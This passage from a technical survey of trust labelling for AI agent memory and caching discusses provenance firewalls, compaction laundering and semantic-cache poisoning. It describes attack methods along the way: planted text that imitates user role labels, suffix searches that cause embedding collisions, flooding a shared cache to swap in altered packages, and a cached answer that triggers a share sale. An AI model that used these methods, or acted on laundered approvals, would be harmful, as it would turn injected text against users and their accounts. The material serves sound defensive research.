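Confident wording shouldn't make a note more trusted either. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets a note's reliability to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, so confident text can't raise a note above its channel's limit. The researchers report that up to 50 false notes from a low-trust channel didn't change a belief based on four trusted notes, but they assumed that every channel already had the correct trust score. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) similarly caps the trust level of what a program writes to memory at the program's own level.

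Like the gate, the overwriting rule delays some correct updates until somebody confirms them. The delay is acceptable for a bank account but a nuisance for a supplier's opening hours. The firm could code an exception that lets level-2 messages replace level-3 notes about opening hours, and the replacement would then have level 2.

### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which carries labels from the writing of a memory to a later action. It addresses attacks that span two tasks. In the first task, the agent reads a stranger's text and a model turns it into a memory that looks like the user's own history. In the second, the agent retrieves this memory and uses it to justify an action.

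The firewall stores each memory as a record with six fields, m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| c | the text of the memory |
| s | the source, taken from the channel |
| τ | the trust level |
| h | the history of rewrites |
| r | risk labels |
| e | whether the memory comes from outside material |

The model writes only the text. The surrounding software fills in the other fields from its own log of events, and the gate reads only those fields.

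The trust levels run from lowest to highest as follows:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system

The user's instructions and recorded confirmations are both level 4 on the purchasing assistant's scale. The firewall separates the user's history from confirmation, which is useful for long-term memory because a user who once paid a supplier hasn't agreed to pay it again.

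One memory can contain claims from several sources, so the firewall limits each claim separately. For a claim q in memory m,

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here auth is the trust level, o is an observation such as a web page or a user's message, and supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim q. The claims that matter supply an argument for an action, such as an account or a recipient. If a web page and a user's message both support an account number, the claim gets at most the level "external". It can get a higher level only if a recorded event raises the level for a particular user, target, type of action and scope.

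This limit is looser than the minimum rule because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A web page that led the model to copy the wrong account from a contract would not count as support. The firewall compensates for much of this looseness by requiring confirmation of the exact target before any risky action.

| Type of action | Examples | Level required |
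|---|---|---|
| Reading | searching, opening a page | external |
| Navigation | opening a saved workflow | user history |
| Outside effect | sending an e-mail, deleting a file | user confirmed |
| Purchase | paying, booking | user confirmed |
| Credentials | changing a password | user confirmed |

Before the gate can compare levels, it has to know which memories an action relies on. The firewall works this out in ordinary code:

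1. If the tool call names memory records by their identifiers, the firewall uses those records.
2. If not, it takes the call's targets, such as accounts, files or web addresses, and converts them to a standard form.
3. It looks for the same targets in the metadata of the retrieved memories. An exact match takes priority over an alias, and an alias counts only if the platform can translate it into a definite target.
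4. If several memories match, it keeps them all and uses the lowest level.
5. If the match is partial, unclear or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as support and again uses the lowest level.

Suppose the purchasing assistant tries to pay the account ending in 4471. Its memory contains the web note about 4471 and the user's confirmation of a payment to the account ending in 2208. A system that only checked for a confirmed payment would allow this one. The firewall matches the account number, finds the web note and blocks the payment. If the user has confirmed a payment to 4471, that record takes precedence over the web note. Without this rule, anyone could block a confirmed payment by publishing the account number.

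In step 1, a misled model could cite the identifier of an unrelated confirmation, so code should also check that the cited record names the same target as the call.

Each entry in the next table gives three percentages: attacks that succeeded, legitimate actions the agent completed, and legitimate actions the defence blocked. The model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for the first two tests. In the third, an attack counted only if it changed something on a real local web server.

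| Defence | Constructed cases | AgentDojo tools | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 / 100 / 0 | 49 / 4 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 |
| Filter for risky content | 20 / 50 / 50 | 28 / 0 / 8 | 30 / 0 / 100 |
| Gate without preserved provenance | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Full firewall | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

The perfect scores in the last row are largely a result of how the tests were designed. Every legitimate risky action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a gate that reads those records correctly will always separate them. In the AgentDojo column, legitimate actions rose from 4 per cent without a defence to 100 per cent with the firewall. A gate that only blocks actions can't cause such a rise, which probably happened because the firewall used memories written with a different prompt.

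The laundering rates are more informative than the attack rates, because a memory can be full of wrongly trusted notes even when few attacks succeed. With memories written by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, only 8 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but in 99 per cent of cases the memory presented outside text as the user's history or something similar. Laundering was common with all six models that Xu and colleagues compared as memory writers. These were mostly small models from 2024, though, and current ones may keep track of sources better.

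The researchers also tested parts of the firewall separately. When they searched finished summaries for signs of their source, attacks succeeded exactly as often as without a defence (87 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B and 100 per cent with Llama3-8B on the constructed cases), because the summaries had already lost the source. Asking the model to mention sources in the memory's text mostly failed too, with attack success rates of 97 and 100 per cent for the same two models. It reduced attacks to zero on one set of converted AgentDojo records, but the researchers attributed that to how they had converted the data. A filter that ran on the source-preserving memories before each action stopped every attack in these tests, so the tests don't show that the full gate is better than a filter.

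The tests with damaged metadata show how much the firewall depends on its records.

| Fault in the metadata | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 89% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78% |
| 10% of outside sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 9% | 100% |
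| 10% of risky actions relabelled as reading | 11% | 100% |

Missing metadata makes the firewall refuse more legitimate actions, because it treats a missing source as unknown. Relabelling outside text as user history did no harm, since risky actions require the higher level "user confirmed". Almost every forged confirmation led to a successful attack. The zero attack rate therefore holds only if attackers can't forge confirmations or risk labels and the platform assigns both correctly. The result also doesn't cover attackers who trick the user into giving a real confirmation.

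Poor retrieval also caused refusals. When the researchers added 20 distracting memories and retrieved only 10, the agent completed 79 per cent of the legitimate actions, because the right confirmation was often not among the 10. Retrieving 20 raised this to 99 per cent. An assistant can also look up confirmations directly by account number instead of using a similarity search, where other memories may rank above them.

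### Confident wording and a second source

A model may not notice that a memory is doubtful if the memory store has rewritten it as fact. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that decides whether a fictional employee may open certain files. The employee had the lowest clearance, but someone had remarked in passing that she had become an administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote the remark as a flat statement of fact in every trial, while a store that kept the conversation verbatim never did.

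Kwon then gave five models the false claim in different wordings and counted how often they granted access that they should have refused.

| Wording of the false claim | Wrongly granted requests |
|---|---|
| plain statement | 81% with every model |
| plain statement, attributed to a user | 47 to 81% |
| plain statement, attributed to an official system | 81% with every model |
| with "probably" | 0 to 40% |

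The confidence of the wording influenced the models more than its source did. Attribution to a user made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some hedges worked, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. The five identical results of 81 per cent are not independent measurements, because the models granted whatever the false clearance allowed, and the random seed that generated the requests fixed the share of such requests at 81 per cent.

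Warnings were unreliable. With no warning, the models wrongly granted 72 per cent of requests when mem0 supplied the memory, though this figure again depends on the mix of requests. Tagging the memory as unverified reduced this to between 28 and 52 per cent, still far too high for access decisions. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agent then passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. A printed trust level may have the same weakness as the "unverified" tag, which is another reason for code to check the stored label.

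A second source restored correct decisions. When Kwon gave three of the models an official staff directory to check the memory against, they decided every request correctly. The directory was always right in this test, so the result doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date or controlled by an attacker. In the purchasing firm, paid invoices could again serve as the second source for an account number, as long as the account numbers on them didn't come from the same web page.

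The problem can also occur without an attacker. In another test, the employee really had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the memory products never received. The products kept the old role as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated the memory and the agent made no wrong grants.

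Kwon also changed the prompt for extracting memories to tell the model to keep words such as "probably". Wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 per cent, but the share of requests the agent passed to a person rose from 35 to 70 per cent. Memories of confident statements stayed usable. This improvement is easy to make, but it can't stop an attacker who writes a confident lie. A hedge records how sure the speaker was, which is different from a trust level, so a system should store both.

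These scenarios are all small and constructed, and most tests had between 10 and 72 decisions per model. They show that the failure can happen but don't measure how often it does in real use. The main models were also much less capable than today's best. In a separate test of hedged claims, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5 per cent of requests when the claim was hearsay.

### Compacting a long conversation

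Compaction is harder to avoid than other consolidation, because a conversation that outgrows the model's context has to be shortened. The program around the model sends the conversation to a summariser, discards the original and continues from the summary. Before compaction, each message has a role that shows whether it came from the user, the model or a tool.

Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined this step in nine coding agents in *Compaction Laundering*. Five of them flatten the conversation into one long text before summarising it, and label each speaker within that text. The other four keep the roles in separate fields that message writers can't change. Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in material that the agents read, then checked whether the summary recorded it as the user's own instruction. It did in 87 to 100 per cent of runs with the five agents that flatten the conversation, and in no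 runs with the other four.

Each agent was run only 15 times, so an agent with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 20 per cent. But the difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance. It arises because a stranger can imitate the written label that marks the user's words in a flattened conversation, and nothing in the text distinguishes the imitation from the real label. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same words without an imitated label, the success rate in one of the flattening agents fell from 87 to 6 per cent.

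False approvals also persist through repeated compaction. A planted claim that entered the first of five successive summaries was still in the fifth, and in 52 of 54 series the summaries attributed it to the same source throughout. The first compaction is therefore the one to protect. In live sessions, one of the agents acted on the false approval in three of six cases, and in none of five sessions without planted text.

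A warning in the summariser's prompt reduced laundering by only about 13 per cent with an Anthropic model and 25 per cent with one from OpenAI. A check in ordinary code did better. The code still has access to the user's real messages, so it can test whether each instruction in the summary resembles them more closely than it resembles the untrusted text. If it doesn't, the code marks the instruction as having no known author. This caught 77 per cent of the laundered approvals and wrongly marked 2 per cent of the legitimate claims. An attacker who imitates the user's style would probably get past the check more often, but Dabirsiaghi hasn't tested that.

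The safest fix is to keep roles typed all the way to the summariser. If a program has to flatten them, Dabirsiaghi recommends escaping any role labels inside tool results so that the summariser reads them as ordinary text. The program can then run the code check on the finished summary. It should also store a source with every item in the summary and keep that source in later summaries. It shouldn't put the summary back into the conversation as a message from the user.

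Suppose the purchasing assistant has read the supplier's web page during a long conversation. When the conversation is compacted, the summary gets the context's current label, level 1. If the program then inserts the summary as a user message and the labelling code gives every user message level 4, the web page's claims rise from level 1 to level 4, and the gate would allow a change to the supplier's bank account. Level 4 should therefore depend on a record that the logged-in user typed the message, not on the role in the message format.

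Typed roles don't replace the minimum rule either. In the agents that kept roles, the planted text often still reached the summary, but it was attributed to a document. Because the summary draws on that document, it needs the document's trust level.

The assistant can regain its high context label. The program can keep the user's messages verbatim at level 4 and store the summary of everything else behind a variable, as FIDES does with low-trust search results. A new context that starts with only the instructions and the user's messages has level 4 again, and falls to level 1 only if the model opens the summary. Short replies are harder to handle, because a "yes" means nothing without the question, and the model may have written that question after reading the web page. The program should therefore store each approval with the exact action the user approved, including the account number.

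## Caching answers and updating labels when a source changes

A cache saves time and money by storing results for reuse. A cached result outlives the run that produced it, so it needs its own trust label. Engineers often put caches in serving software outside the agent's code, where people tend to overlook trust levels.

### Five caches and their labels

The purchasing assistant could use five kinds of cache. A key is the information a cache compares with a new request to decide whether a stored entry fits.

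| Cache | What the key must contain | What the label must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched pages | the address and anything else that changes the page, such as a login | the page, the address and the program that fetched it |
| Retrieval results | query, floor, index version, reader's access rights | each chunk separately, and the list as a whole |
| Exact-match answers | full question, standing instructions, model version, floor, access rights, and any earlier conversation that the model used | everything the model had read when it wrote the answer |
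| Semantic cache | embedding of the question, plus the other fields of an exact-match key | the same as for exact-match answers |
| Prefix state | exact tokens of the prefix, model version | all the text in the prefix |

If the cache key leaves out something that affects the result, the cache can return a result that doesn't fit the request. For instance, if the key doesn't include the floor, a task with a floor of 3 could receive a list of chunks retrieved for a task with a floor of 1. The list needs its own label because low-trust pages may have displaced better documents from it.

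A semantic cache returns a stored answer when the new question is similar enough to an old one. All other fields, such as the model version, should match exactly.

Prefix state is the model's internal state after it has read the opening of a prompt. Many prompts open with the same instructions, so serving software saves this state and reuses it. Reusing it doesn't lower the context label, because the new prompt contains the same text and the label already accounts for that text's trust level. This holds only when the text matches exactly. Some systems also reuse state for similar text, which creates the same risks as a semantic cache.

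### The label of an entry and the effect of a hit

Under the minimum rule, a cache entry takes the lowest trust level among everything that affected it, including the request and the code that produced the entry. When a run reads the entry, that level counts towards the context label, as it would for any other text.

The request counts toward the answer's trust level because its wording can produce a false answer from good documents, as in "Now that filters cost 46 euros, what do we pay for ten?" If the model wrote that question after reading a level 1 web page, the question is also level 1.

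Level 4 is for instructions from the user the assistant is serving, so a colleague's question shouldn't count as level 4 in a shared cache. The firm gives employees' shared notes level 2, and it could treat colleagues' questions the same way. An answer to a colleague's question would then have at most level 2, even if it drew only on contracts. To get shared answers at level 3, the firm could schedule a job that runs a reviewed list of standard questions against the contract archive.

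Suppose the cache stores answers without labels. On Monday, the user asks what price the firm agreed for filters. The assistant reads 40 euros in the contract and 46 euros on a web page, and it answers "46 euros", which has level 1. On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks the assistant to check an order and correct the price if it is wrong. Correcting the price requires level 3. The assistant has read only a contract clause on discounts, so its context label is 3. It then looks up the agreed price, and the cache returns "46 euros". Because the cached answer has no label, the context label stays at 3 and the gate allows the wrong correction.

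If the cache entry had a label, the context label would fall to 1 and the gate would block the correction. If the lookup also had a floor of 3, the system would treat the entry as a miss and generate a new answer from the contract, and the correction could go ahead at 40 euros.

### One labelled cache or one cache per level

Rejecting low-trust entries causes more cache misses, and how many more depends on how often questions repeat. Suppose the assistant makes 1,400 lookups in a day. A hundred common questions each come up ten times, six times in tasks with a floor of 1 and four times in tasks with a floor of 3. Two hundred rare questions each come up twice, once with each floor. The lookups come in random order, no entry expires during the day, and each answer gets a trust level equal to the floor of the task that produced it.

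In a cache without labels, only the first lookup of each question misses, so there are 100 × 9 + 200 × 1 = 1,100 hits. If tasks with a floor of 3 reject level-1 answers, each question always has one miss for those tasks. It has a second miss if a task with a floor of 1 looks it up first, which happens 60 per cent of the time for common questions and 50 per cent for rare ones. The expected number of hits is then 100 × 8.4 + 200 × 0.5 = 940.

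| Design | Expected hits | Floor-3 lookups that receive level-1 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One cache without labels | 1,100 | 340, with no sign of the low level |
| One cache whose labels lower the reader's context label | 1,100 | 340, each dropping the run to level 1 |
| One labelled cache with a floor on each lookup | 940 | 0 |
| Separate caches, where a task may also read higher levels | 940 | 0 |
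| Fully separate caches | 800 | 0 |

Fully separating the cache loses 300 cache hits. Letting tasks with a low trust floor read high-trust answers recovers 140 of them, and does no harm because a task that accepts level 1 can also use a level-3 answer.

A labelled cache with floors gets as many hits as separate caches with this one-way reading, but a single program that skips the label check can pass off a web page's claim as trusted. With separate caches, the storage system can deny low-trust sessions permission to write to the level-3 cache, so the protection doesn't depend on every reader. Separate caches can also have separate size limits, which prevent a flood of low-trust entries from pushing out the good ones, as can happen in a shared cache.

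GitHub's *Cache Memory* describes how AI agents can read files saved by earlier runs at the same or a higher integrity level, but not a lower one. If a workflow (an automated script) sets a minimum integrity level, the cache key includes that level. Before a run, the system merges in the files from all higher levels, and the higher-level version wins any conflict. Afterwards, it saves changes only at the run's own level. A "merged" run reads only what other "merged" runs wrote, while a run at "none" reads everything. The run's level is always the workflow's minimum, so an "unapproved" run that read only merged code still saves its files as "unapproved". This limits reuse, but the system doesn't have to track what each run has read.

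### How a shared cache exposed a release pipeline

The company behind Cline, a coding assistant, had no such separation. Rizwan (2026) recounts in *Post-mortem* that the company set up an AI agent in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands, so an instruction planted in a report could make it run an attacker's code. The agent had few permissions in the project, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which held the credentials for publishing new versions.

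According to Willison, both workflows stored their software packages under the same key. The key combined the operating system with a hash of the list of required packages and didn't include who had written the entry. Existing entries couldn't be changed, but GitHub deletes old ones once a cache passes 10 gigabytes. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store altered ones under the same key. The release workflow would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials.

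A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but the company didn't act until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to release an unauthorised version, which installed an unrelated, harmless program and stayed available for about eight hours. Rizwan explains how the cache could expose the token but doesn't trace the theft. The company no longer uses the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

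Four months later, GitHub changed its service so that a workflow can no longer write to the main branch's shared cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). The workflow can still read the cache, and if it tries to save something, it logs a warning and continues. Like Biba's policy, this prevents low-trust programs from writing to higher levels. If such workflows need cached files, a trusted workflow can save them, much as the purchasing firm's scheduled job would save answers.

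### Attacks on semantic caches

In a semantic cache shared by many customers, an attacker can plant an entry just by asking a question, because the service stores the answer for everyone. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the question they expected from the victim and added text that produced the answer they wanted. For example, an attacker could follow "What is the best VR device today?" with a request to introduce an obscure brand. This succeeded in 76 to 93 per cent of attempts on semantic caches from AWS, Azure and Alibaba, depending on the service and the wording. In GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, the poisoned answer also appeared for about 96 per cent of rephrased questions.

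The attacker's text can be about a different subject. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key collision. Their program, CacheAttack, starts with a malicious prompt and searches for a suffix that moves the prompt's embedding close to that of the victim's question, while keeping the text fluent enough to pass filters. It tests candidates on a public embedding model, then sends the best one to the real service and uses the response time to tell whether the victim's question now hits the planted entry.

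The researchers trace the weakness to the purpose of the key. Unlike a content hash, a semantic key has to stay nearly the same when the wording changes, or the cache would rarely hit. This makes collisions much easier to find. They also derive a lower limit on errors. If a stored answer is right for a share v of incoming questions and the cache returns it for a share h, then

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − v / h

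With v = 20 per cent and h = 25 per cent, at least a fifth of the hits are wrong. The formula gives no information when h is smaller than v, and it doesn't involve an attacker, so the experiments are stronger evidence of the danger.

In those experiments, the slower version, which tested every candidate directly on the target, made 86.9 per cent of victims' questions hit the planted answer in GPTCache and reached 85.8 per cent in a cache that reuses model state for similar text. The faster version, which tested on the public model first, reached 83.1 and 80.4 per cent in those two caches. On AWS and Azure, the slower version reached 80.6 and 88.3 per cent. These figures come from only 50 questions, but a simpler search method reached only 36 per cent on the GPTCache test.

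Caching is riskier when the stored answers include tool calls. In a demonstration with a trading agent, an attacker's prompt produced an answer that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. The cache stored this answer and returned it when a victim asked about market news, and the agent sold the victim's shares. If cached answers carried trust labels, the order would have the trust level of a stranger's request, and a gate that requires the account holder's own instruction would refuse it.

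*From Similarity to Vulnerability* also tests a secret text, or salt, that the service adds to every question before computing the embedding. The salt lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stops all attacks between users, but Wu and colleagues point out that one person rarely asks the same thing twice, so most of the savings disappear.

### Checking whether a stored answer fits

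Two defences from 2026 keep the shared cache and try to recognise bad hits. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer, because the attacker controls the question but has less control over what the model writes. When a new question matches a stored entry, a model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The system compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer and returns the stored answer only if the two openings are similar.

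In their main tests, the cache returned 0 to 4 per cent of malicious entries, down from 79 to 95 per cent. Harmless rephrased questions still hit the cache 85 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 per cent without the check. An attacker can get around the check by having the model give the correct answer first and then the malicious text, which succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. The researchers prove that LaCache detects attacks with high probability, but the proof assumes that the malicious answer differs clearly in meaning from the genuine one.

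Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, argue that a hit is valid only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, which similar embeddings can't guarantee. They look for leftover text in the stored question. Suppose an attacker has asked "What price did we agree for filters? Use the new price of 46 euros", and the user later asks only the first sentence. Deleting the second sentence from the stored question makes it more similar to the user's. The researchers call this increase the Deletion Gain:

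DG(k, q) = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Here k is the stored question, q the new one, s any shortened version of k that the system tries, and E the embedding. If deleting text raises the similarity from 0.86 to 0.98, the Deletion Gain is 0.12. Deleting a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also produce a gain, so an Answer Check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. In the example, the stored answer repeats "46" from the deleted text, so the system rejects the hit.

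The researchers compared several defences, setting each to reject about 5 per cent of valid hits. The table gives the share of poisoned entries each defence blocked.

| Defence | Key collisions | False answer appended to the question | Fluent rewritten question | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 96% | 37% | 24% | none |
| LaCache | 100% | 37% | 39% | 108.5 ms |
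| Language model as judge | 100% | 70% | 72% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 98% | 96% | 82% | 0.02 ms |

The researchers designed the fluent attack themselves and took LaCache's time from the LaCache paper. LaCache also did far better in its developers' tests, probably because many of those attacks produced advertising, refusals or malicious links, which don't look like genuine answers. A wrong fact in an otherwise normal sentence, such as a false account number, is much harder for LaCache to detect.

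Invalid cache hits are also common without an attacker. When the researchers replayed 63,796 real chat prompts with a similarity threshold of 0.90, 84 per cent of the hits were invalid according to the benchmark's grouping of equivalent prompts.

Neither defence tracks provenance. LaCache compares two answers, and Deletion Gain checks for a mismatch between two questions. *Similarity Is Not Validity* assumes that the stored question contains all of the attacker's text, which isn't true of a system that reads the web. In the filter example, the user's question on Monday was innocent and the false price came from a web page, so Deletion Gain would find nothing to delete. LaCache might generate the same false price again if its model read the same page. The other measures don't record sources either, although giving each user their own cache separates entries by who asked.

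A cache entry created by a stranger's request gets at most level 1, so a lookup with a floor of 3 will never return it, however close the embeddings are. A lookup that accepts level 1 could still return a planted answer, so a mismatch check is useful there. The check also helps with accidental mismatches among high-trust entries, such as when the cache returns a level-3 answer about last year's prices for a question about this year's. For lookups that lead to an action, the firm should use exact matching, which avoids most such mismatches.

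### Keeping the list of sources

So far each entry's label has been fixed, but the levels of its sources can change. Suppose a summary draws on three sources at levels 3, 2 and 1, so the system stores level 1 for it. If an authorized person later endorses the level 1 source, raising it to level 3, the summary's correct level becomes min(3, 2, 3) = 2.

The system can't determine this from the stored number. A summary with sources at 3, 3 and 1 would also have level 1 and should now rise to 3, while one with sources at 3, 1 and 1 should stay at 1. The system therefore has to store a list of everything that shaped the entry, including the request, the programs involved and any uncited sources. The list takes little space, since sixty identifiers of 16 bytes each come to less than a kilobyte.

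The list also needs the content hash of each source as the model read it. If the supplier's page showed "46 euros" when the assistant summarised it and shows "40 euros" when a manager approves it, her approval covers only the new text. The system should raise the old summary's trust level only if the approved page's hash matches the stored one.

With these lists, code can compute an entry's label at each cache hit from the current trust levels of its sources. The label is then never out of date, and looking up a few dozen numbers takes far less time than calling a language model. The system could instead store the label and update it whenever a source changes, which makes hits faster but requires finding every affected entry.

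### When a source loses trust

Suppose the firm learns that somebody broke into the supplier's account on its portal. The firm can't tell who wrote the recent messages, so it lowers their trust level from 2 to 0.

1. It lowers the source's level before doing anything else. Otherwise a running session could create a new entry with the old level while the search is under way.
2. It finds every entry that lists the source, then every entry that lists one of those, and repeats this until it finds no more. An index from each source to its derived entries makes the search fast.
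3. It computes new levels, starting with the entries closest to the source.
4. It deletes entries that are too low for any task or that contain a known falsehood, and keeps the rest with their new levels.
5. It lowers the context label of every running session that has read an affected entry, and lists the actions that earlier sessions took on the basis of one, so that a person can check them.

For five entries in the assistant's caches, the result might look like this.

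| Entry | Made from | Old level | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal message | the portal | 2 | 0 |
| Supplier summary | contract, portal message | 2 | 0 |
| Answer about delivery dates | user's question, supplier summary | 2 | 0 |
| Answer about opening hours | user's question, website, portal message | 1 | 0 |
| Answer about prices | user's question, contract | 3 | 3 |

Entries need at least level 1 to be used in answers, so the system deletes the three derived entries at level 0 and keeps the portal message only as evidence. It can then write a new supplier summary from the contract alone, at level 3. If it had deleted only the answers, the assistant would have written them again from the old summary.

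The search has to repeat because a single search for the portal message would miss the answer about delivery dates, which lists the summary but not the message. If each entry stored the full list of original sources, one search would be enough, but the lists would be longer.

GitHub has a simpler method for changes to the rules themselves. The key in *Cache Memory* includes a hash of the guard's policy, so any change to the policy makes all the old entries unreachable, and the system doesn't have to search for the affected ones. But it also loses the entries that the change didn't affect, so this method suits a rare change of policy better than a single hacked account.

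### Expiry times

Many caches rely on expiry instead, which deletes each entry after a fixed time. Expiry needs no source lists, and it is the only protection against a change that nobody notices, such as a page the supplier quietly corrected. But it leaves an entry in use until the time is up, even if the firm already knows the source is bad. With an expiry time of 24 hours, an answer written an hour before the firm discovers the break-in stays in use for another 23 hours. Expiry also deletes answers every day that are still good.

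Short expiry times don't stop an attacker who can plant the entry again. Alibaba's semantic cache deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, and Wu and colleagues waited for the old entry to expire before planting their own. Replanting it every 10 seconds takes 8,640 requests a day. The researchers assumed a rate of 40 requests every three hours for ordinary users, and at that rate an attacker would need 27 accounts.

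Expiry times also have to pass from sources to derived entries. Suppose a cached web page expires at noon, and at 11:50 the assistant uses it to write an answer that is cached for 24 hours. The system would keep serving an answer based on the old page until 11:50 the next day. To prevent this, the system can give each entry the earliest expiry time among its inputs, just as it gives the entry their lowest trust level.

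## Raising a trust level safely

The minimum rule can lower a trust level automatically but can't raise one. The longer a system runs, the more of its content ends up at the lowest level, unless somebody can raise the level of particular items. That ability has to be tightly restricted, because anyone who can misuse it can get around the rule.

### How fast labels sink

Suppose 5 per cent of the chunks in the purchasing assistant's index are at level 1, the rest are at level 3, and each prompt draws ten chunks independently. A prompt avoids level 1 only if all ten chunks are at level 3, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent of prompts fall to level 1.

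Suppose the assistant keeps a running summary and combines it with ten new chunks each round. After r rounds the summary depends on 10r chunks, so the share of summaries at level 1 is 1 − 0.95^(10r).

| Rounds | Chunks behind the summary | Summaries at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 64% |
| 3 | 30 | 79% |
| 4 | 40 | 87% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |

If each second-round summary instead combined ten first-round summaries, it would depend on 100 chunks, and 99 per cent of summaries would be at level 1 after only two rounds.

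Real searches return related chunks rather than random ones, so web pages about one supplier tend to turn up together. Nearly every prompt about that supplier may then drop to a lower trust level, while prompts about other suppliers keep theirs. Setting a minimum trust level or writing a separate summary for each level prevents the drop, but only by keeping the web content out. That doesn't help when the firm needs the content, for instance because the supplier really has changed banks.

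Military computing had the same problem with secrecy labels, which become more restrictive as they rise. The ADEPT-50 system of 1967–8 used a high-water mark, under which a file took on the highest secrecy level in use when somebody opened it. If someone writing a confidential document looked up a word in a shared, unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became confidential. It became secret when someone writing a secret report checked a spelling, and top secret when someone consulted it for a top secret briefing, although its contents never changed.

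*Security Policies* (Anderson, Stajano and Lee) describes a chronic tendency for files to migrate to the highest classification. It also describes an attempt to let labels "float" with the information on intelligence analysts' workstations. A correct implementation raised the labels too far and too fast, while versions that raised them more slowly missed some of the flows they were supposed to block.

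LOMAC, a Linux extension, applied Biba's low-water mark with two levels. A program that receives network traffic drops to the low level and can no longer change the password file, even if an attacker takes it over. According to Anderson and colleagues, tasks such as logging then became tricky and needed specially trusted code.

### What an endorsement should cover

Exceptions can make a security rule useless even when a system formally follows it. McLean showed this with an imaginary design called System Z, in which users can ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. System Z formally satisfies Bell-LaPadula, the standard military model for secrecy, yet anyone can end up reading any secret. Similarly, an assistant with a button that approves everything on the screen would formally follow the minimum rule but make it useless.

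An endorsement therefore needs limits on who can give it, which item it covers, what use it permits and how long it lasts. The record for the supplier's new bank account could look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorser | the user, after phoning the supplier on the number in the contract |
| Item | the claim that the supplier's account ends in 4471, with the full number and the content hash of the page |
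| Change | from level 1 to level 4 |
| Use | one change to this supplier's bank account |
| Expiry | after the change, or after seven days |

The phone number has to come from the contract because the web page could list the attacker's number. Only the one claim is raised to a higher trust level, because the user has checked nothing else on the page. The operator should set the highest level that each person can grant, and the model should not be able to grant any.

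When code needs an item's level for a particular use, it takes the higher of the item's own level and the level granted by any endorsement still valid for that use. A summary written from the endorsed claim can also get a higher level for the bank change if all its other inputs are high enough, but for every other purpose the claim still counts as level 1.

Purple Penelope, a UK government program that added secrecy labels to Windows NT, let users lower the secrecy of their own work. It asked for confirmation through a "trusted path", a part of the interface that other programs can't imitate or operate, and recorded each change in an audit trail. Anderson and colleagues point out that a clever malicious program could still attach secret material to something the user wanted to release. Similarly, a user who approves a supplier's message for its delivery date could also raise the trust level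 of a new account number in the message. Endorsing individual values avoids this, because the user can approve the date without approving the account number.

### GitHub's labels and reactions

GitHub's integrity filtering lets maintainers endorse material with tools they already use. A project can name certain issue labels, such as "human-reviewed", as approval labels, and an item that carries one rises to "approved". These labels are visible tags on an issue or pull request, separate from the hidden trust labels. If the project turns on the reactions feature, a thumbs-up or heart from a maintainer also raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or "confused" face lowers it to "none" by default.

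GitHub Next lists six steps for working out an item's level:

1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on the project's list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to "approved".
3. An approval label raises it to "approved".
4. An endorsing reaction raises it to "approved".
5. A disapproving reaction caps the level and overrides steps 2 to 4.
6. If the project has blocked the author, the filter always removes the item.

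Consider an issue filed by somebody with no history in the project.

| Event | Level afterwards |
|---|---|
| The stranger files the issue | none |
| A maintainer adds an approval label | approved |
| A second maintainer gives a thumbs-down | none |
| A third maintainer adds a heart | none |
| The project blocks the author | blocked |

The heart has no effect although it came later, because the steps depend on the kind of signal, not its date. One doubtful maintainer can therefore overrule several who approve. This is a sensible default, since a wrong refusal deprives the agent of one item, while a wrong approval can let a stranger influence the agent. None of these signals can raise an item above "approved". To reach "merged", it has to become part of the main version.

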